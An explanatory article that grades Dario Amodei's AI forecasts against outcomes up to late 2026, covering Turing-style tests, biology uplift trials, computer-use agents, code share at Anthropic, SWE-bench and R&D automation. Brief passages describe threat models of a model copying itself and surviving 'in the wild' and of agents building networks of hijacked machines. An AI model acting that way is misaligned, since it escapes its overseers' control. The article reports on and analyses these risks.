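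The AI Futures Project is mainly concerned with when AI will automate AI research, whereas the Metaculus question requires a single system to pass several tests, including playing the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and seeming human in a long conversation. Passing those tests takes far less than powerful AI, and the date could slip because nobody had put one system through all of them, even while models kept improving.

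Both are still easier to learn from than Amodei's dates. The AI Futures Project publishes the reasoning behind its revisions, so a critic can dispute an assumption and see how much it changes the answer. Metaculus keeps its question's wording fixed and records how the median moves, although it can't show why each volunteer changed a forecast. The separate essay on timing that Amodei mentioned in both October 2024 and January 2026 could have explained why his earliest date moved by a year between those mentions.

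## How did the claims that have come due turn out?

By 4 December 2026, no forecast for powerful AI had reached its latest date, but several narrower forecasts had. Amodei was right or nearly right about conversation and about AI that operates a computer. His dates for programming were too early, by months if he meant Anthropic's own code and by longer if he meant everyone's. Public evidence cannot settle his 2023 claims about biology and science, because they were either too vague or too dangerous to test.

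| Claim | Made | Due | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model seems well educated for an hour | August 2023 | August 2025 to August 2026 | Probably met |
| AI can supply every missing step in a biological attack | July 2023 | July 2025 to July 2026 | Untestable in public, and unproven |
| AI brings extraordinary insights across much of science | July 2023 | July 2025 to July 2026 | Untestable |
| AI takes actions on a user's computer | April 2024 | July 2024 to October 2025 | Met |
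| A model reaches ASL-3 | April 2024 | End of 2025 | Met, as a precaution |
| A model reaches ASL-4 | April 2024 | 2025 to 2028 | Open |
| A model scores 90% on SWE-bench | November 2024 | September to November 2025 | Late |
| AI writes 90% of code | March 2025 | June to September 2025 | Late at Anthropic, missed for the industry |
| AI writes essentially all code | March 2025 | March 2026 | Missed, though he said only "may" |
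| One person runs a billion-dollar company | May 2025 | End of 2026 | Open |
| AI does most or all of a software engineer's work | January 2026 | July 2026 to January 2027 | Open |

### An hour's conversation

The closest published test of the 2023 conversation claim is *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego published it in March 2025, five months before Amodei's window opened. Each participant exchanged messages with a person and a model at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. Participants chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time.

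But the conversations lasted five minutes rather than an hour, and a longer conversation gives a model more chances to contradict itself. The researchers had also told GPT-4.5 to play a young, internet-savvy person. When GPT-4.5 didn't have those instructions, participants took it for the human only 36% of the time.

The second problem matters less for Amodei's claim than it would for a strict Turing test, because seeming well educated depends mostly on what a model knows and how well it talks. A model that can explain both tax law and organic chemistry might seem very well educated but fail a Turing test, because hardly anyone knows that much.

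In March 2025, Amodei was already treating a similar claim as settled. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a Council on Foreign Relations transcript, he recalled predicting in about 2019 that within five years people would talk to models as they do to human beings, and that models would know as much as people. He cited the success of such predictions in arguing for his next ones. "Probably met" seems fair for a claim with such a low threshold, though an hour-long test would make the verdict firmer.

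### Biology and science

The biological claim is much harder to grade. It is about what a model can do without safeguards. Researchers cannot ethically ask novices to build a weapon, so they use harmless laboratory work instead.

Active Site, a research group, ran a randomized trial of this kind in the summer of 2025, as the window was opening. It gave 153 novices a series of tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic code. Some could use AI and the internet, and the others only the internet. About four people with AI (5.2%) finished the core task, compared with about five without it (6.6%).

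This is evidence against the claim as of mid-2025, because Amodei had said that the models of 2023 lacked practical laboratory know-how. However, so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the success rate, roughly ten people would have finished with it and five without, a difference that chance could still explain. The trial also used the models available at the start of the window, so its result doesn't reflect the following year of progress.

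Anthropic's own findings were more worrying. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, the stricter set reserved for models that could help people make such weapons. It said it had not established that the model could do this, but could no longer rule it out. In his January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 suggested models might be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas. He thought models without safeguards were probably approaching the ability to guide someone with a science degree in another field through the whole process.

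"Approaching" means that in January, halfway through the window, he did not think models had reached that point. They may have reached it by July, but the public evidence doesn't show that they did. Even a clear miss would be weak evidence of poor judgment, since he had told Patel the odds might be 50-50. He also told the interviewer Ezra Klein in April 2024 that models gave at most a small advantage over a Google search, and that the people who dismissed the risk might be right.

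Amodei's other claim to the Senate, that AI "may facilitate extraordinary insights" in science, fails as a forecast because almost any result would fit it. One possible example of such an insight is a project Anthropic published in April 2026 on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. A team of Claude agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Supporters and critics could disagree about whether this is the beginning of a revolution in discovery or good engineering, and Amodei's wording is too vague to settle it.

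### Agents and safety levels

In *What if Dario Amodei Is Right About A.I.?*, an episode of The Ezra Klein Show from 12 April 2024, Amodei said he expected AI to book trips, reserve restaurants and take actions on a user's computer within three to 18 months, "with increasing levels of ability". That October, Anthropic released a test version of Claude that could operate a computer. The forecast came true easily, partly because he hadn't said how reliable the AI would be.

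Amodei estimated that it would take three to 24 months to get agents that worked really well, such as one that could do a junior software engineer's job or plan a child's birthday party. These jobs can involve 20 or 30 steps, and a mistake at any step can spoil the result. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 30 steps without an error only 21% of the time. That rises to 74% at 99% accuracy per step, and to 97% at the 99.9% accuracy he mentioned. He guessed that one to four more generations of models would be enough.

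That window closed in April 2026, and Amodei was roughly right about software. Anthropic says that in May, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended programming tasks its staff gave it, though another copy of Claude graded the results. The birthday party is harder to assess because people can't check a party plan the way they check code. Amodei had agreed with Klein that this difference would make coding agents advance substantially faster.

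Klein also asked him to guess when models would reach the next two AI Safety Levels. According to a reposted transcript, *KleinAmpdei Transcript Truncated*, he said ASL-3 "could easily happen this year or next year", and ASL-4 at any time from 2025 to 2028. Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 in May 2025, seven months before the first forecast's deadline. The forecast came true only in the sense that the company acted as if the model had reached ASL-3. Two months earlier, Amodei had told the CFR audience that an ASL-3 model could let an unskilled person do things that currently take a PhD in virology, and nobody had shown that Opus 4 could do this.

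For ASL-4, Amodei admitted to Klein that Anthropic had not fully specified the level. He described it in two ways:

- **Misuse.** A model could greatly strengthen a state such as North Korea, China or Russia, which is much harder than helping an amateur.
- **Autonomy.** A model would be close to being able to copy itself and survive "in the wild", without anyone running it.

Anthropic had not declared any model to be ASL-4 when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in early 2026 and stopped using the levels as its main steps. It may now never make the announcement that would have settled the forecast. The forecast's window had almost three years left, so the rewrite is not a sign that Anthropic was avoiding a failed prediction. But it shows that a forecast is weaker when the forecaster's own company sets the threshold and can redefine or abandon it.

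The fairest way to grade the claim now is by the two descriptions of 2024. On autonomy, Amodei seemed to think in September 2026 that models had some way to go, since he said the danger of agents establishing a lasting network of hijacked machines was six to 12 months away. That timing would still be well within his window.

### Whose code?

Amodei made his best-known short-term forecast at the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March 2025. According to the CFR transcript, he said he thought AI would be writing 90% of the code "in three to six months", and that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ...". The deadlines were September 2025 and March 2026.

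He didn't say whose code he meant, but "the world" suggests programming in general, and he was answering a question about jobs across the economy. On that reading he was badly wrong. When the six months were up, The Information, a technology news site, asked Claude to grade the prediction, and Claude gave it an F. Citing industry surveys, it estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code, but only 20% to 25% of the code that companies put into use. A chatbot's estimate is weak evidence, but this one would have to be far too low for the claim to be true. Even Google, which builds its own AI models, said AI generated 75% of its new code in 2026.

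The kinder reading is that Amodei meant Anthropic. In October 2025 he told Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether AI wrote 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei said it did on many teams, but "not uniformly".

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that month that he was wrong about Anthropic too. It estimated, from public remarks and private conversations with employees, that AI wrote about 50% of merged code, meaning code that programmers add to a shared codebase. A minority of teams had reached 90%. The overall share might have been closer to 90% if every useful script counted, including those run once and thrown away, but most people wouldn't understand the claim that way.

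Redwood Research expected Anthropic to reach 90% between December 2025 and June 2026, nine to 15 months after the prediction. Individual programmers got there sooner. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, reported in January that Boris Cherny hadn't written any code for more than two months, though he runs Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and so isn't a typical programmer.

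The best figure for the whole company came in June, when Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026. Anthropic called this conservative because it couldn't always identify Claude's work and because the remaining lines included some that software had generated automatically. Its leaders' estimate of 90% or more included scripts and experiments. By November an Infobae headline also put the figure at 90%. On the usual measure, Anthropic was still short of 90% eight months after the deadline, or only just reaching it. Claude's share had risen from low single digits to more than 80% in 15 months, so Amodei was right that it would rise sharply but expected it to happen too soon.

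He judged the prediction more generously, telling Patel in February 2026 that it had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic. He also said he had made it eight or nine months earlier, but it had been eleven. Counting from when he said he made it would move the deadline from September 2025 to as late as December.

Redwood Research objected more to this reluctance to admit a miss than to the optimism. It also tried to measure how much the miss should count against Amodei. If he thought there was about a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six months, he left a 35% chance of falling short. Redwood's analyst, who had expected it to fall short, estimated that his own probability for that outcome would have been just over twice Amodei's, a scoring advantage of slightly more than one "bit". That is a modest penalty for a single forecast, though the analyst worked out his own odds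 afterward.

### What the share of code leaves out

Patel had a more basic objection, that a share of lines says little about productivity. Compilers, the programs that turn a programmer's instructions into something a computer can run, already write all the machine code, and nobody says they have replaced programmers. Amodei agreed that 90% of lines was "a very weak criterion". He told Patel that people had wrongly taken him to mean that companies would no longer need 90% of their engineers, and he put several milestones in order:

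1. AI writes 90% of the code.
2. AI writes all of it.
3. AI does 90% of today's software engineering tasks from start to finish, including testing and writing documents.
4. AI does all of those tasks.
5. Demand for software engineers falls by 90%.

Anthropic's figures show how much the first and last of these can differ. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, the remaining 20% would be 1.6 times what a typical engineer merged per day in 2024. People must have written less than that, since Claude's share was above 80% and people didn't write all of the rest. Even so, AI can write most of a company's code mainly by adding code that nobody would otherwise have written.

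Amodei's November 2024 forecast that models would score 90% on SWE-bench within ten months to a year was easier to check. A year later, the top score was about 81%, by Claude Opus 4.5. In June 2026 Anthropic described the benchmark as saturated, meaning that models were scoring about as high as errors in the questions allow. So the milestone again came later than he forecast, this time by about seven months at most.

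### Engineers and a one-person company

At Davos in January 2026, Amodei forecast that models might do "most, maybe all" of a software engineer's work in six to 12 months. This forecast concerns the third and fourth milestones, and its window runs until 20 January 2027. The best evidence so far is an index Anthropic published in September, which covers AI research as well as engineering.

The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at level 3 "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5 it finds the problem, decides what to do, and builds, tests and deploys the solution by itself. In August Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. It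 was at level 3 or above for more than 90% of the work, and at level 5 for none of it.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explained how Anthropic had calculated this. The company sampled internal records from July, including Slack messages, and extracted about 15,000 tasks. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. Anthropic was therefore using its own product to evaluate itself, and if the model set the line between "collaborates" and "leads" slightly too low, the headline figure could change a great deal.

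Claude led 26% of the work in August, well short of "most", but the share was rising fast. If it kept gaining about four percentage points a month, it would reach roughly 47% in January. If instead the odds that Claude led a task kept multiplying by about 1.8 each month, the share would reach 87% in January. The forecast could come true on time if "end to end" allows for a person supervising. If it means that engineers have nothing left to do, success by January is very unlikely, because the level in August was zero. In June Anthropic said that people reviewing Claude's code had become a bottleneck, so engineers still had work.

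Another claim falls due on 31 December. At Anthropic's developer conference in May 2025, Amodei answered "2026" when asked when the first billion-dollar company with a single human employee would appear. People could disagree about whether a company qualifies. It might be worth a billion dollars because a few investors paid a high price for a small stake, or because it has enormous sales, and a founder with no employees might still depend on dozens of contractors. A strict test would require one person doing the work with AI, and a value that somebody had actually paid. Even a company that passed would be better evidence of what AI lets one person sell than of whether AI can outthink a Nobel Prize winner.

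### A test for the main date

Powerful AI had not arrived, and whether it was late depends on which wording of the claim one uses. Apart from the claim about code, Anthropic had named few milestones to expect beforehand if its date was right. In November 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, the analyst at Redwood Research who gave powerful AI a 6% chance of arriving by early 2027, tried to work out what those milestones would be.

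In his reading, powerful AI must be able to take over AI research and remote scientific work. It must also be able to do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, with enough copies to do perhaps a quarter of that work in America at once. He would call the forecast clearly false if AI obviously could do none of these things by the start of July 2027. That deadline is generous, since "early 2027" would normally end in March or April. He thought AI research would be the easiest to judge, because AI companies will automate it as soon as they can and their employees will know when they have.

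Greenblatt then assumed that Anthropic would finish training powerful AI in March 2027, and worked backward. He borrowed the order of events from *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by the AI Futures Project in which comparable AI arrives that September. He judged that real models in October 2025 were about four months behind the scenario. That left 27 months of its progress to fit into 17 months, so he shortened each stage to about 60% of its original length:

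| By | AI in this schedule can | Research engineers work |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Usually complete tasks that take an engineer a day | 1.8 times as fast |
| June 2026 | Usually complete tasks that take two weeks | Almost 3 times as fast |
| September 2026 | Usually complete tasks that take many months | About 5 times as fast |
| December 2026 | Do virtually all research engineering | Not needed for most of the work |
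| February 2027 | Do virtually all AI research and development | Not needed for most of the work |
| March 2027 | Meet the definition of powerful AI | Not needed for most of the work |

Anthropic never endorsed this schedule, but if progress is fairly smooth, events have to roughly follow it. A sudden breakthrough could make the early milestones irrelevant.

Greenblatt doubted it would, mainly because that would be much faster than existing trends. METR's measurements suggested that by the end of 2026 models would complete 16-hour software tasks about half the time, but only three-hour tasks 80% of the time. He thought they would do worse on the messier work inside an AI company. They would also have to beat the best engineers, not just good ones, and the last few skills they lacked might be the hardest to teach. Even after AI could do all the engineering, he thought powerful AI might take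 another one to four years.

Greenblatt accepted that powerful AI could arrive sooner if AI sped up its own development long before it replaced engineers, but he thought this effect would come too late. He estimated that making engineers ten times faster might make AI progress only about 70% faster. He had more sympathy for the argument that models had gone from barely doing independent software work to doing it decently in 18 months, so another 18 months might be enough. He gave this some weight because METR's trend was short and might not last.

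He was right to be cautious about the trend. In the spring of 2026, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, about eight months earlier than he had projected. Greenblatt had guessed that models could handle tasks half as long on a company's own engineering work, which in this case means at least eight hours, or a working day. His schedule put that milestone in March, though he personally expected it around December. Progress in the first part of the year was therefore closer to the schedule he doubted than to his own forecast.

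After March, though, the schedule gets much steeper and requires AI to handle two-week tasks by June 2026. That month, Anthropic wrote that AI might be capable of tasks lasting weeks in 2027, at least half a year later than its date for powerful AI seemed to require.

The schedule has AI doing virtually all research engineering by December, but according to the index, Claude led only 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August and did none of it alone. That figure is better evidence of how Anthropic divides the work between Claude and its staff than of how fast the work goes, though Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called it the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models.

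Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. By November, Anthropic was warning investors that the pace of overall progress might imminently double. Greenblatt's schedule requires more than even a doubling by the end of the year, because the largest advances have to come in the final months.

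He thought Anthropic should be able to tell from its inside view by the end of 2026 whether its forecast was going to fail. If so, he wanted it to admit this without waiting for July 2027. Amodei's own forecast allows more time than the company's. On the evening he made the code prediction, four days after Anthropic's letter to the White House, he told the CFR audience that models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners would come in "another two years, three years, maybe four years". He put his confidence at 70% or 80%, and the four years end in March 2029.
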